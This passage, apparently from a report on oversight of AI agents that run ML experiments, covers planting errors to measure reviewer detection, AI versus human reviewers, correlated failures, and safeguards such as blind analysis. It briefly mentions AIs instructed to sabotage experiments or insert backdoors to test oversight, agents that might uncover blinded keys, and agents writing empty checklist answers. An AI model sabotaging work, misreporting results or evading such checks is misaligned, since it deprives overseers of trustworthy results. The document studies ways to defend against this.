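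Fault seeding also works badly if a reviewer can't recognise some kinds of error. *Errors in visual search* distinguishes random misses from systematic ones. People missed clearly visible targets mostly at random, but missed more of the hard-to-see ones consistently. Similarly, a tired reviewer may overlook a duplicate today and find it tomorrow. But a reviewer who doesn't know that filling in missing values can leak test data will miss that flaw every time. If the planted errors are all duplicates, the estimate won't account for leaks the reviewer can't recognise.

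### How many planted errors a group needs

A group needs many more than 20 planted errors to tell whether its reviewers are getting worse. Even with 50, if reviewers find 35, the 95% confidence interval for their 70% detection rate runs from about 56% to 81%.

Comparing two periods takes still more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, a group needs this many planted errors in each period:

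[1.96 × √(2 × 0.60 × 0.40) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.50)]² / 0.20² ≈ 93

Here 0.60 is the average of the two rates. For a fall from 70% to 60%, the number of planted errors needed rises to about 356. Both calculations treat the errors as independent. If the same few people review all of them, the results depend partly on who those people are, and the group needs more errors or more reviewers.

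Suppose 12 reviewers each check five projects a week, and one in every ten projects contains a planted error. The group will accumulate six results a week and reach 93 in about four months, by which time each reviewer will have met only about eight planted errors. A reviewer who finds six of eight could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 41% to 93%, so results that help estimate the group's rate provide very little information about any one person's.

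### A programme for an ML group

Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies test their oversight by instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate evaluation results, then measuring how often the oversight catches it. A programme for ordinary reviewers could use the accidental flaws that agents already produce.

| Flaw | How to plant it | Where a reviewer can find it |
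|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Copy some test examples into the training data | A comparison of the two datasets |
| Selection on test scores | Choose the best run by its test score instead of its validation score | The code that selects the run |
| Weak baseline | Tune the new method 20 times and the baseline once | The trace log |
| Wrong quantity | Measure the model's fit to simulated data instead of real data | The path from the data to the metric |
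| Misreported number | Present one seed's score as the average of three | The files from each run |

Each planted flaw should affect the result or how people interpret it, and should leave the same traces as a natural error. If someone changes a script without rerunning it, the reported score won't match the code, and a reviewer may notice that mismatch instead of the intended flaw. An agent can avoid this by rerunning the altered experiment and writing a new report, which takes some computing.

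In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors of four types in 30 recent papers, at three levels of severity: subtle, clear and blatant. They spread each paper's errors over three copies so that no copy contained an unrealistic number. An ML group could grade planted duplicates in the same way, with an overlap of 2%, 15% or 60%. It is more serious if reviewers start missing blatant errors than if they miss only subtle ones.

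Planting errors in one project in ten may be enough to measure the group's detection rate. Keeping reviewers alert might take more, since a sixth of all the displays in Becker and colleagues' first experiment were planted. Nobody knows what share would work for ML reviewers, but a group could try different shares in different months and compare how many natural errors people find.

Reviewers should know about the programme and agree to it, but not know when a planted error is coming. A custodian outside the review team keeps a private list of the errors and their locations, and a second person confirms that each one is a real flaw. If an AI reviewer normally comments on projects first, it should also receive the version with the planted error, and the custodian should record whether it found the error. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the human reviewer found the error or repeated the AI's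 comment.

The custodian should plant errors only in a copy of the project, never in the original. The reviewer receives the altered copy, and the review software prevents anyone from using the copy's code or results, even if the reviewer approves it. As soon as the reviewer submits a judgement, the software reveals the flaw and provides the original with the differences marked. The rest of the review still applies to the original, so the reviewer needs to check only the parts that changed.

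Copies also need an expiry date, in case a review stalls and someone quotes the false result. The custodian should keep the copies out of shared results and any data that agents might later learn from. Projects that support urgent decisions should be exempt, because even a short delay could do harm.

Counting false alarms takes more judgement, because a reported error that nobody planted may still be real. Zubeldia and colleagues faced the same problem with papers they had left unaltered, and sorted the issues AI reviewers raised into confirmed, false and ambiguous. An ML group could ask someone who doesn't know which errors are planted to sort all the reports from a random sample of reviews. Where possible, that person should fix the suspected flaw and rerun the experiment to see whether the result changes. The group can then publish the number of false alarms per project alongside the detection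 rate.

### How many generated errors are usable

Writing hundreds of convincing flaws by hand would take a long time, so a group may want a language model to write them. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) did this in *FLAWS* for 623 papers accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 listed each paper's main claims, then rewrote passages to introduce errors that would invalidate those claims. The team removed errors that were invalid or too easy to find, along with any that the software could not insert into the text or that prevented the paper from compiling to a PDF.

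| Errors left after each step | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Removing invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Removing errors the model judged too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Removing edits that did not match the original text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Removing errors the same model could find | 1,560 | 632 |
| Producing a PDF | 1,287 | 468 |

Only 32% of Gemini's errors and 5% of GPT-5's survived. The team then kept one per paper for each model, which left 713 for the benchmark. In a sample of 59 errors from each model, people judged 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT-5's to be valid scientific errors. The rest mostly restated a paper's assumptions or limitations.

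At these rates, a group that needs 93 valid errors would have to generate about 320 with Gemini or 1,900 with GPT-5. Software discards most of the invalid ones, so people would have to check only about 100. Newer models may produce fewer invalid errors.

Most of GPT-5's discarded errors were too easy rather than invalid. Removing them made sense for a benchmark for AI models, where the best of five models identified only 39.1% of the remaining errors, even with ten attempts per paper. But natural errors include easy ones, so a group that kept only the hard errors would underestimate how often its reviewers catch flaws. An error that is hard for a language model also isn't necessarily hard for a person. The FLAWS errors are changes to a paper's text, while planting an error in an experiment means changing the code, results and logs as well, which can go wrong in more ways.

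### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

A fair criticism of fault seeding is that nobody knows how closely planted errors match natural ones. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of errors in their benchmark may differ from the mix in real papers. One remedy is to take natural errors that a group's reviewers missed in the past and plant them in projects those reviewers haven't seen. These errors are realistic, but they don't include any that the group never discovered.

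A group can learn about defects it discovers late through what Chan and colleagues call oversight effectiveness retrospectives. A company would take random samples of AI-generated work, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs of how an agent monitored a training run. For each item, it would record whether a person reviewed it, the kind of review and how much AI helped. It would also record any defects, how serious they were and whether they were found during review, after review or once the work was in use. The company would then report the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find.

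Chan and colleagues expect this to take more effort than the other measures of oversight they recommend to companies. People may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and much work is partly human and partly AI-generated. Companies may also be reluctant to share results that reveal weak oversight.

Retrospectives and planted errors can correct each other. In the earlier example, fault seeding suggested that 10 natural errors remained after review. Suppose the group finds 25 more over the following year. The reviewers then caught 30 of at least 55 natural errors, or at most about 55%. They caught 75% of the planted errors, so their detection rate for natural errors was at most about three quarters of their rate for planted ones. The group can use this ratio to adjust its next estimate.

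Even without this correction, a falling detection rate can be informative if the difficulty of the planted errors stays the same. The custodian could keep it steady by preparing a large set of errors in advance and assigning them to periods at random. The projects will still change as agents take on harder work, so the group should also keep some older projects for people who haven't reviewed them.

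### Gaming, trust and cost

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors by their style or by unusual file dates. They may also concentrate on the types that the custodian prefers. To detect this, the custodian could reserve a few types for occasional use and compare their detection rates with those of the usual types. Managers also have an incentive to make the errors easier, because that produces better scores, so someone who doesn't report to them should choose the errors.

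Rewards could improve detection, but they could also make gaming worse. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets improved people's detection of rare ones. A group could give extra credit for finding serious errors that were not planted. This credit is harder to game than credit for planted errors, and it rewards people for finding the errors the group cares about.

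The programme could also damage reviewers' trust in the agents, which was Bainbridge's objection to making a computer fail on purpose. Telling reviewers right after each review which flaw was planted reduces this risk, since they won't blame the agent for it. They may still resent the tests, especially if a manager uses a handful of results to judge their performance. The group should share only combined results and give each reviewer their individual results privately. Reviewers should report every suspected flaw as if it were natural, because someone who assumes an odd result is a test might ignore a real problem.

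If preparing and checking a planted error takes two hours of staff time, and the reviewer spends another hour on the feedback and the original version, the 93 errors for one period would take 279 hours, or about seven weeks of one person's work. For 12 reviewers over four months, this is roughly 3% of their working time. A group of five who each receive one planted error a month would need about 19 months to reach 93, which is too long to notice a decline early. Small groups could pool their errors and results if they used the same definitions of a flaw and a false alarm.

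## Can AI reviewers catch what people miss?

A group whose reviewers miss many planted errors could train the reviewers or hand more of the checking to AI. Deskilling matters much less if AI reviewers catch the flaws that people miss. People miss about half of the bugs planted in short programs and an even larger share of the major errors planted in papers. An AI reviewer can read a whole project in minutes, and AI reviewers are improving quickly. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the best agent's detection rate rose from 47.7% with a model from February 2026 to 71.9% with one from July. A review by the later model cost about three dollars.

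This case assumes that AI reviewers don't all miss the same flaws, and that someone can tell which of their findings are right.

### Bugs that had passed human review

The benchmark has 1,000 open-source tasks, half with bugs that developers caught before merging and half with bugs that the original human reviewers missed. Claude Opus 5, the best model, identified 79.6% of the caught bugs and 64.2% of the missed ones within its first five comments. Yang and colleagues did not count false alarms.

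Agents found bugs less often under some conditions. The table converts the study's odds ratios into detection rates, using as a baseline a bug that an agent would find 60% of the time.

| Difference from the starting case | Odds of detection multiplied by | New detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the changed lines | 2.62 | 80% |
| The bug is more severe | 1.91 | 74% |
| The change has a wider mix of code, tests and settings | 0.80 | 54% |
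| The change is larger (by one standard deviation) | 0.59 | 47% |
| The change is meant to fix another bug, not add a feature | 0.52 | 44% |
| The bug affects ease of use, not function | 0.45 | 41% |

The agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but described the bug correctly in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. On 800 further tasks from two private repositories at a large company, detection fell by up to 25.5%. One reason was that only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks.

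Agents also accepted authors' descriptions of code without testing them. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a comment and the change's description both described what the code should do. Every model endorsed a condition in the code that did not produce the described behavior.

An agent-run experiment combines several of these difficulties. It is often a large new project that mixes code, data and settings, and the agent that may have made a mistake also wrote the comments and report.

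### Errors in data analyses

Lee and colleagues studied 72 student projects, which are closer to machine-learning experiments than most software is because they fit models to data and draw conclusions. About five students reviewed each project, with access to the code, and the instructor checked and combined their comments. Four versions of a Claude agent then reviewed the same projects. The version without special instructions reported six or seven major problems per project that people had not raised.

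Lee and colleagues confirmed some of these by hand. In one disease model, the number of people losing immunity should have depended on how many had recovered, but the code used the number infected. All four agents found this error, which the human reviewers missed. In another project, only the agents noticed that a function drew new random numbers each time it ran, when it should always have returned the same likelihood for the same inputs. But nobody checked every one of the agents' findings, so their false alarm rate is unknown.

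The agents also missed most of the human reviewers' points. Each version raised only 32% to 36% of them on average, and all four missed the same 271. More than half of these concerned the interpretation of results or the logic of the argument. For example, people recognised when a flat likelihood curve meant that the data could not determine a parameter, not that the fitting had failed. Misreading a result in this way can lead to a wrong conclusion even when the experiment's code is correct.

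### Planted errors as a test of AI reviewers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and to two commercial review tools. GPT-5.5 did best, finding 71 of the 100 errors, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 did worst, finding 30. All the systems together found 93. Another AI model matched the systems' comments to the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of the matches.

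The first errors Litvak tried were too easy for the models, so he made the test harder by deleting information as well as changing it. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, he deleted a statement that the study had reported all its measures and exclusions, along with details of its preregistered plan. No system flagged the possibility of unreported measures.

An agent that tries 20 methods and reports only one leaves a similar gap. The trace log shows the other attempts, but someone reading only the report has to think to ask about them. This may be one reason the AI reviewer that Luo and colleagues tested did much better with logs and code than with the paper alone.

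The results also depend heavily on the model and its instructions. In the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81.1% of 180 errors planted in machine-learning papers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro with a one-sentence request for a referee report found 11.1%. Detailed instructions raised the rate for the coding agent Claude Code from 34.4% to 73.3%. Claude Code could also download the papers that a manuscript cited, but its records from the astrophysics papers show that it never did.

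For most of these systems, under 10% of the problems they reported in unaltered papers were false alarms. Mathematical objections were much less reliable, and 67% of those the leading systems raised about the machine-learning papers were wrong, according to the benchmark's automatic checks. A group that relies on an AI reviewer would therefore need to test its own configuration with planted errors, as it would test people, and repeat the test when the model changes.

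### A pipeline that checks its own tools

Fang Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, describes agents that analyse X-ray data from a space telescope and write any software tools they lack. Each new tool must pass automatic checks, such as repeated test runs and a scan for phrases that often accompany invented data. A second model, from a different company than the model that wrote the tool, then reviews the code. Finally, a person decides whether to add the tool to a trusted collection.

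Zhou planted 65 defects in the tools, including invented values, a reversed sign and tests that could not fail. The automatic checks stopped 18, and the AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 46 of the other 47. Together they caught 64. The missed defect was a test that checked nothing, and the same reviewer rejected it when Zhou submitted it again.

The AI reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 changes that contained no planted defect. Zhou says most of its objections were about real weaknesses in the code or its tests, so these rejections weren't all false alarms. The eight models tried as the reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 planted defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 changes without one. The three models that caught the most defects also rejected the most changes without a planted defect.

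The figure of 64 out of 65 probably overstates how well the checks would catch natural errors. Eleven of the planted defects came from objections the AI reviewer had raised during earlier analyses, so it could already find errors of that kind.

A person reported one natural error that the checks had not caught. A human-written helper function in the trusted code dropped the data from one of the telescope's three detectors and added uncertainties where it should have added variances. The checks apply to new tools, but this function was in the older code those tools build on. ML experiments also depend on older code, such as a group's shared scripts for loading data or scoring models, and an AI reviewer that is given only the new code would miss errors there.

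The pipeline was better at detecting an odd result than explaining it. In a test on the star system Cygnus X-1, all 14 of its measurements agreed with published values within three standard errors, but the ten of those that measured the degree of polarization were all too low. The agents reported this pattern but did not find its cause. A paper on a related pipeline traced it to the way the analysis weighted the X-ray data.

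### How AI reviews compare with expert reviews

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from AI and human reviews of 82 *Nature*-family papers. The AI reviewers, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, could read each paper's code and supplementary files. Newer models have since replaced all three.

The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2's criticisms were less often correct (86.2% compared with 92.3%), but the correct ones were more often significant. The comparison may favour the AI reviewers because they were limited to five criticisms per paper, while people could add any number of minor ones. It also doesn't measure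 what share of a paper's flaws the reviewers found.

About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in the human reviews, and roughly 82% of these were correct. The AI reviewers therefore made valid points that people had missed, though these were less often highly significant than the points both had raised.

The scientists' most common complaint was that AI reviewers lacked knowledge of what was normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for omitting details that, according to the scientist judging the review, CERN keeps internal. Another common fault was claiming that a paper had left something out when it hadn't. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution had not dealt with a known bias in its data, but the paper gave an equation for correcting it. In Litvak's test, AI reviewers made the opposite mistake and missed real omissions.

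### Do different models fail independently?

Software engineers once hoped to make programs safer by having separate people write several versions of the same program and using the output most versions agreed on. This works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

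Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Each version was very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. In two cases, eight versions failed. The students had worked separately, but some inputs were harder than others, and different students made mistakes on the same ones.

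Litvak's results allow a similar check on AI reviewers. Suppose a group uses one system from each supplier: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the commercial tool Refine.ink, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Reviewer3. They found 71, 60, 57, 42 and 30 errors. If they failed independently, the number that all five missed would be about

100 × 0.29 × 0.40 × 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.70 ≈ 2.

The five actually missed at least seven, since no system found those. The commercial tools may also run on the other suppliers' models, which would make their failures even less independent. Combining systems raised the total from 71 to 93, a smaller gain than independent failures would have allowed.

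Combining models helped less in code review. Yang and colleagues found that a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol caught 57.3% of bugs. An agent that merged three runs of this model caught 60.8%, and one that merged reviews from three different models caught 59.8%. The difference from Litvak's result may come from the scoring. Litvak credited an error if any system mentioned it anywhere, whereas Yang and colleagues' agent had to select findings for a single list, and only the first five counted. A combined review may include the right answer too far down the list for a busy person to read it.

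AI reviewers of *Nature*-family papers also tended to make the same criticisms as each other. When the study paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another, 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% from two people. The gap is partly due to length, since AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and human reviews about nine. Two identical lists of four match in 4 of 16 pairs (25%), while two identical lists of nine match in only 9 of 81 (11%). Even allowing for this, the AI reviewers agreed with each other much more than people did. One AI reviewer and one person matched in about 5% of pairs, so adding an AI reviewer to a human panel brings more variety than adding a second AI reviewer to the first.

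An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the agent that ran the experiment, so Zhou used models from different companies. In five trials where both models came from OpenAI, the AI reviewer still rejected 2.8 submissions per trial, as many as in any other pairing. The reviewer showed no sign of leniency, but it may still have overlooked the same flaws as the agent. Agents can also run an AI review and fix what it finds before a person sees the work. The remaining flaws will then tend to be those that AI reviewers miss, so another AI reviewer will catch a smaller share of them than its benchmark score suggests. Similarly, several AI-produced alignment studies could agree because they share an error.

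### Who settles a disputed finding?

AI reviewers reduce the work of searching for flaws but leave people with many findings to judge. The 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. He did not count how many were false.

Checking a specific error that an AI reviewer has reported is often easier than finding it unaided, and takes less skill. If the AI reports that a script copies test examples into the training data, a person can look at the relevant line, remove the copies and rerun the experiment. In Lee and colleagues' study, one agent reported that a project had changed the code for its epidemic model without rebuilding the model, so the supposedly new results came from the old version. A person confirmed this by inspecting two places in the code.

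Other findings require more understanding. The project that confused infected with recovered people made a second error by never subtracting people from the recovered group when they lost their immunity. Two of the four agents reported it. The third agent's fix for the first error left the second in place, and the fourth's formula was also wrong. To choose between their suggestions, a reviewer has to know that the total population should stay constant and see which version of the code keeps it constant.

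Reviewers also have to judge how much a flaw matters. In another project, all four agents correctly pointed out that a graph was not the kind of likelihood curve the students said it was. Lee and colleagues thought the agents had exaggerated the problem, because the graph was a reasonable first approximation. Someone who has never fitted such a model would have trouble knowing whether to discard the result or correct the label.

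Even experts may not settle whether a criticism is correct. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms and agreed on whether they were correct 85.8% of the time. But most criticisms were judged correct, so the scientists would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. The published figures imply that both scientists considered a criticism incorrect or unclear in only 36 of the 165 cases where at least one did. They agreed on how significant a criticism was only 59.9% of the time.

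A group could ask another AI model to judge whether each criticism is correct. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on this 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. But a judge that called every criticism correct would have agreed with them about 89% of the time, so the score doesn't show that the model can recognise incorrect criticisms.

In Zhou's pipeline, the agent managing the work can dispute a rejection, but the same AI reviewer then reconsiders it. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the tool, three of ten trials ended with an objection unresolved after the last permitted attempt. The pipeline then discards the code, which is safe but may waste good work. A person who wanted to keep the tool would have to decide whether the objection was justified.

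The best way to settle such a dispute about an ML experiment is often a new run whose result depends on who is right. If an AI reviewer says that a baseline lost only because the agent hadn't tuned it, someone can give both methods the same number of tuning attempts and compare them on fresh data. An agent can run this test, but if the agent also designs it, a person has to be able to tell whether it is fair. And if the agent and the AI reviewer make the same mistake, as the models did with the Selenium code, there will be no dispute to prompt a test.

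## Can fixed procedures replace expert intuition?

A group can run the same checks on every experiment, even when nobody disputes or suspects the result. Experts rely partly on intuition to notice that a number is too good and to decide where to look for the fault. Viet Nguyen's doubts about the agent's home-made copy of D3M are an example.

A fixed procedure can replace part of expert intuition. It changes the experiment so that people know beforehand what the result should be, and even a beginner can then see when something is wrong. Eklund and colleagues used resting brain scans in this way. But a procedure can expose a flaw only in something it changes or inspects.

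### Procedures that test the data

One precaution is to have a separate custodian hold the test items and their labels, and score the agent's finished model once. The agent then can't train on the test items, choose between methods by their test scores or change how the score is calculated. If the agent can submit many times, it can pick whichever model scored best, so the custodian has to limit the number of submissions. This precaution doesn't help with a weak baseline. It also doesn't catch duplicates that may be in both the training and test data if the custodian took the test items from the same collection as the training data.

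A duplicate search looks for those copies directly. Software converts each item into a short code, called a hash, that is the same for identical items, then compares the hashes of the training and test data. Finding near-copies, such as a reworded question, requires a measure of similarity, and someone has to decide how similar is too similar. The search misses items that look different but are related, such as two scans of the same patient, unless the data show which patient each scan came from.

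In a shuffled-label test, a researcher randomly reassigns the labels so that the inputs carry no information about them, then repeats the whole experiment, including the preprocessing and the choice of the best method. A sound experiment should do no better than guessing. A higher score means information about the test labels is reaching the model or influencing the choice of model. For example, if guessing would give 50% and an agent picks the best of 20 methods by their scores on 1,000 test items, the winner will typically score about 53%. The test misses inputs that give away the answer, because shuffling also breaks the link between those inputs and the labels.

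Shuffling labels is one kind of known-answer test. A researcher can also create artificial data with an effect of known size and check that the code finds it, or compare two settings that should agree, as people did with gradient accumulation. Such tests are good at exposing code that calculates the wrong quantity, but they miss faults in the real data. The known answer must come from outside the code. If a researcher simulates an epidemic with a faulty disease model and then fits the same model to the simulated data, the fit will look excellent despite the fault.

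### Procedures that test the comparison and the code

To compare a new method fairly with a baseline, the researcher decides before tuning how many settings and how much computing each method will get, then chooses each method's best setting on the validation data. This exposes gains that come only from extra tuning. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which new methods were often no better than older ones after a more thorough search of the settings. Even with equal budgets, the comparison is unfair if the agent has left out the strongest baseline or programmed it badly, or if the range of settings excludes the values at which the baseline works best.

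A researcher can expose lucky runs by listing the random seeds in advance, running every method with each seed and reporting all the scores. This procedure doesn't detect flaws that all the runs share, and it can make a wrong number look more certain.

Independent reimplementation by someone who hasn't seen the code exposes bugs in the code and steps missing from the report. Pineau and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on shared code alone, since that code may be wrong. Reimplementation misses faults in the data and in the method as described, and different programmers may make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

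Pineau and colleagues also cite a 2019 attempt to replicate 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply. Authors with sound results may have been more willing to help, but many of the failures could also have come from details missing from the papers.

### Procedures that restrict choices

A frozen plan sets out the question, data, metric, baselines and number of attempts before anyone sees a result. The researcher stores a dated copy that nobody can change, and the reviewer later compares it with the report and the trace log. This comparison can expose a changed metric, a missing experiment or 19 unreported methods. It doesn't expose a mistake in the plan itself, since an agent may faithfully carry out a flawed plan. The reviewer also needs the log to see whether the agent tried things out before it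 wrote the plan.

Blind analysis keeps people from looking for bugs only when a result disappoints them. A custodian renames the methods A and B, or adds a different secret number to each method's scores. The researcher fixes bugs, excludes failed runs and settles the analysis without knowing which method is ahead, and the custodian then reveals the key. Blinding doesn't prevent errors that affect an analysis regardless of what anyone hopes to find. If an AI agent does the analysis, the custodian has to keep the key and the original logs where the agent can't access them, or the agent may work out which method is which.

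### Which procedures reveal the duplicated items?

In the earlier example, 15% of the test items were also in the training data, which raised the reported accuracy from 80% to 82.7%. Suppose there are 1,000 test items and two equally common labels. The table shows what a reviewer would see after each procedure.

| Procedure | Typical result | Does it reveal the duplicates? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate search | 150 matches, with 98% accuracy on these and 80% on the rest | Yes |
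| Test data held by someone else, from the same collection | 82.7% | No |
| Test data held by someone else, newly collected | 80% | Possibly |
| Shuffled labels, if the experiment's code made the copies | 57% instead of 50% | Yes |
| Shuffled labels, if the copies were already in the collection | 50% | No |
| Known-answer test on artificial data | The correct answer, unless the code makes copies | Only if the code makes copies |
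| Equal tuning budgets | 82.7% for the model and 81.5% for the simpler baseline | No |
| Repeated seeds | About 82.7% each time | No |
| Independent reimplementation on the same data | About 82.7% | No |
| Frozen plan | A report that matches the plan | No, unless the plan includes a duplicate search |
| Blind analysis | The same scores once the custodian reveals the key | No |

The result of the shuffled-label test depends on where the copies came from. If the code copies examples after the shuffle and before the split, each copy keeps the random label of its original. A model that memorises these labels as well as it did the real ones will score

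0.15 × 98% + 0.85 × 50% = 57.2%.

If the copies were already in the collection, shuffling gives them unrelated labels, and memorising one doesn't help with the other.

Newly collected test data would lower the score by 2.7 points, but with 1,000 items in each test set, a gap that large could easily be due to chance. The group would need about 3,300 items in each set for an 80% chance of detecting it. The duplicate search compares 98% with 80% within the same test set, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. It is also one of the procedures that take the least compute, since it doesn't require any training.

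Repeating the experiment would only make the reviewer more confident in the wrong number. If the scores from five seeds had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 82.1% to 83.3%, which excludes the true accuracy of 80%. A successful reimplementation on the same data would also seem to confirm the result.

A group would therefore need several procedures, and some take a lot of computing. Testing a new method and a baseline at 20 settings each, with five seeds per setting, takes 200 training runs, compared with 21 if the baseline is tested at only one setting and every setting gets one seed. Agents save the labour but not the computing, so a group may be able to do this for small models but not for its largest training runs. More checks also produce more false alarms, and someone has to decide whether each warning matters. If a sound experiment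 has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent statistical checks, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

### Checklists in machine learning

Several of these procedures appear in checklists for researchers. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 items that 19 researchers from different fields agreed on. They cover how a team dealt with duplicates, whether preprocessing used only the training data, how the team tuned its model and why its baselines were appropriate. For each item, the team gives the page or section where its paper reports the information.

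REFORMS is a checklist for scientists who use machine learning as a tool, although Kapoor and colleagues think parts of it could also help research on machine-learning methods. They cite evidence that checklists have improved reporting in other fields. Better reporting makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't show that papers contain fewer of them. They also note that a checklist may be less useful than direct verification when verification is easy, as it often is for a small experiment that a reviewer can rerun.

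NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. According to Kapoor and colleagues, about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with code and data, compared with more than 75% after the checklist. But NeurIPS also began encouraging authors to submit code in 2019, so the checklist may not have caused the increase. The 75% figure probably refers to final versions, because only about 40% of authors said they had provided code when they first submitted their papers.

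Pineau and colleagues compared those authors' answers with what reviewers saw. At least one reviewer confirmed that code was available for 71.5% of the papers whose authors claimed to have provided it. For the rest, the claim may have been false or the reviewers may have overlooked the code. In 5,298 reviews, the reviewer said that code was available. Reviewers said they had looked at the code in 2,255 of these reviews (43%) and that it had helped them in 1,315. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful.

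NeurIPS's later instructions, reprinted in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), require authors to answer each checklist question "yes", "no" or "NA" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they omit the checklist. In 2024, it also tested an AI assistant that compared authors' answers with their papers. Under the assistant's instructions, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), the justification for a "yes" only has to point to the relevant section. Such an assistant might detect that error bars are missing, but when a paper does report them, it can't determine from the paper whether the code calculated them correctly.

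People also make statements they don't act on. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request. In 1,669 cases (93%), they did not share it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found a similar gap between statements and tests in a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in some detail, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. One person classified the papers, and because the sample was so small, the true share of alignment papers with such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie proposes that researchers register their hypotheses in advance and commission at least one "hostile replication" of every major safety claim, in which an independent team tries to disprove the claim.

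### The conflicting results from surgery

Evidence that surgical checklists save lives is mixed, though Pineau and colleagues cite surgery as a field where one has done so. In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization checklist in eight hospitals around the world. After the hospitals introduced it, the rate of in-hospital deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the rate of complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

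*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied the adoption of checklists across a whole province, comparing about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals before the change with about 106,000 afterwards. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be due to chance, and complications hardly changed (3.86% and 3.82%). The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher. The checklists may therefore have prevented some deaths, but they did not come close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues' results would suggest.

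One possible reason is that staff filled in the checklist without using it properly. Self-reported compliance at Ontario's hospitals was never below 98% after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* questions such figures in its title. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations, and deaths fell only among those patients. Completing it may not have caused the drop, since staff may have skipped items in emergencies, when patients were already more likely to die.

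Training may also explain some of the difference. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of programme to introduce the checklist, but the province did not require formal team training. Apart from the study by Haynes and colleagues, the studies with large benefits combined a checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer checklist. Staff may also have been more careful in the earlier studies because they knew researchers were watching.

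Later research hasn't removed the uncertainty. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviews 13, all of which followed groups of patients or compared results before and after a change. Such studies can't easily separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes at a hospital.

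An AI company that requires a checklist for every experiment and counts the completed forms would be doing something like what Ontario did. Agents make it even easier to give empty answers, because they can write 32 plausible justifications in seconds. Bainbridge had the same concern about operators' written logs.

Requiring results instead of assurances would help. A form could require the number of duplicates found and the model's score before and after their removal, rather than a statement that someone looked for them. Software that the agent can't alter should run the search. Navaie's scoring guide follows a similar principle, giving full marks only for explicit evidence and the lower mark when there is doubt.

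Checking such evidence used to take a lot of work. Kapoor and colleagues describe two journal editors who spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers from their code and data, and succeeded for seven. Agents can now do much of this work, so verifying every answer has become more realistic.

### Flaws that no procedure anticipates

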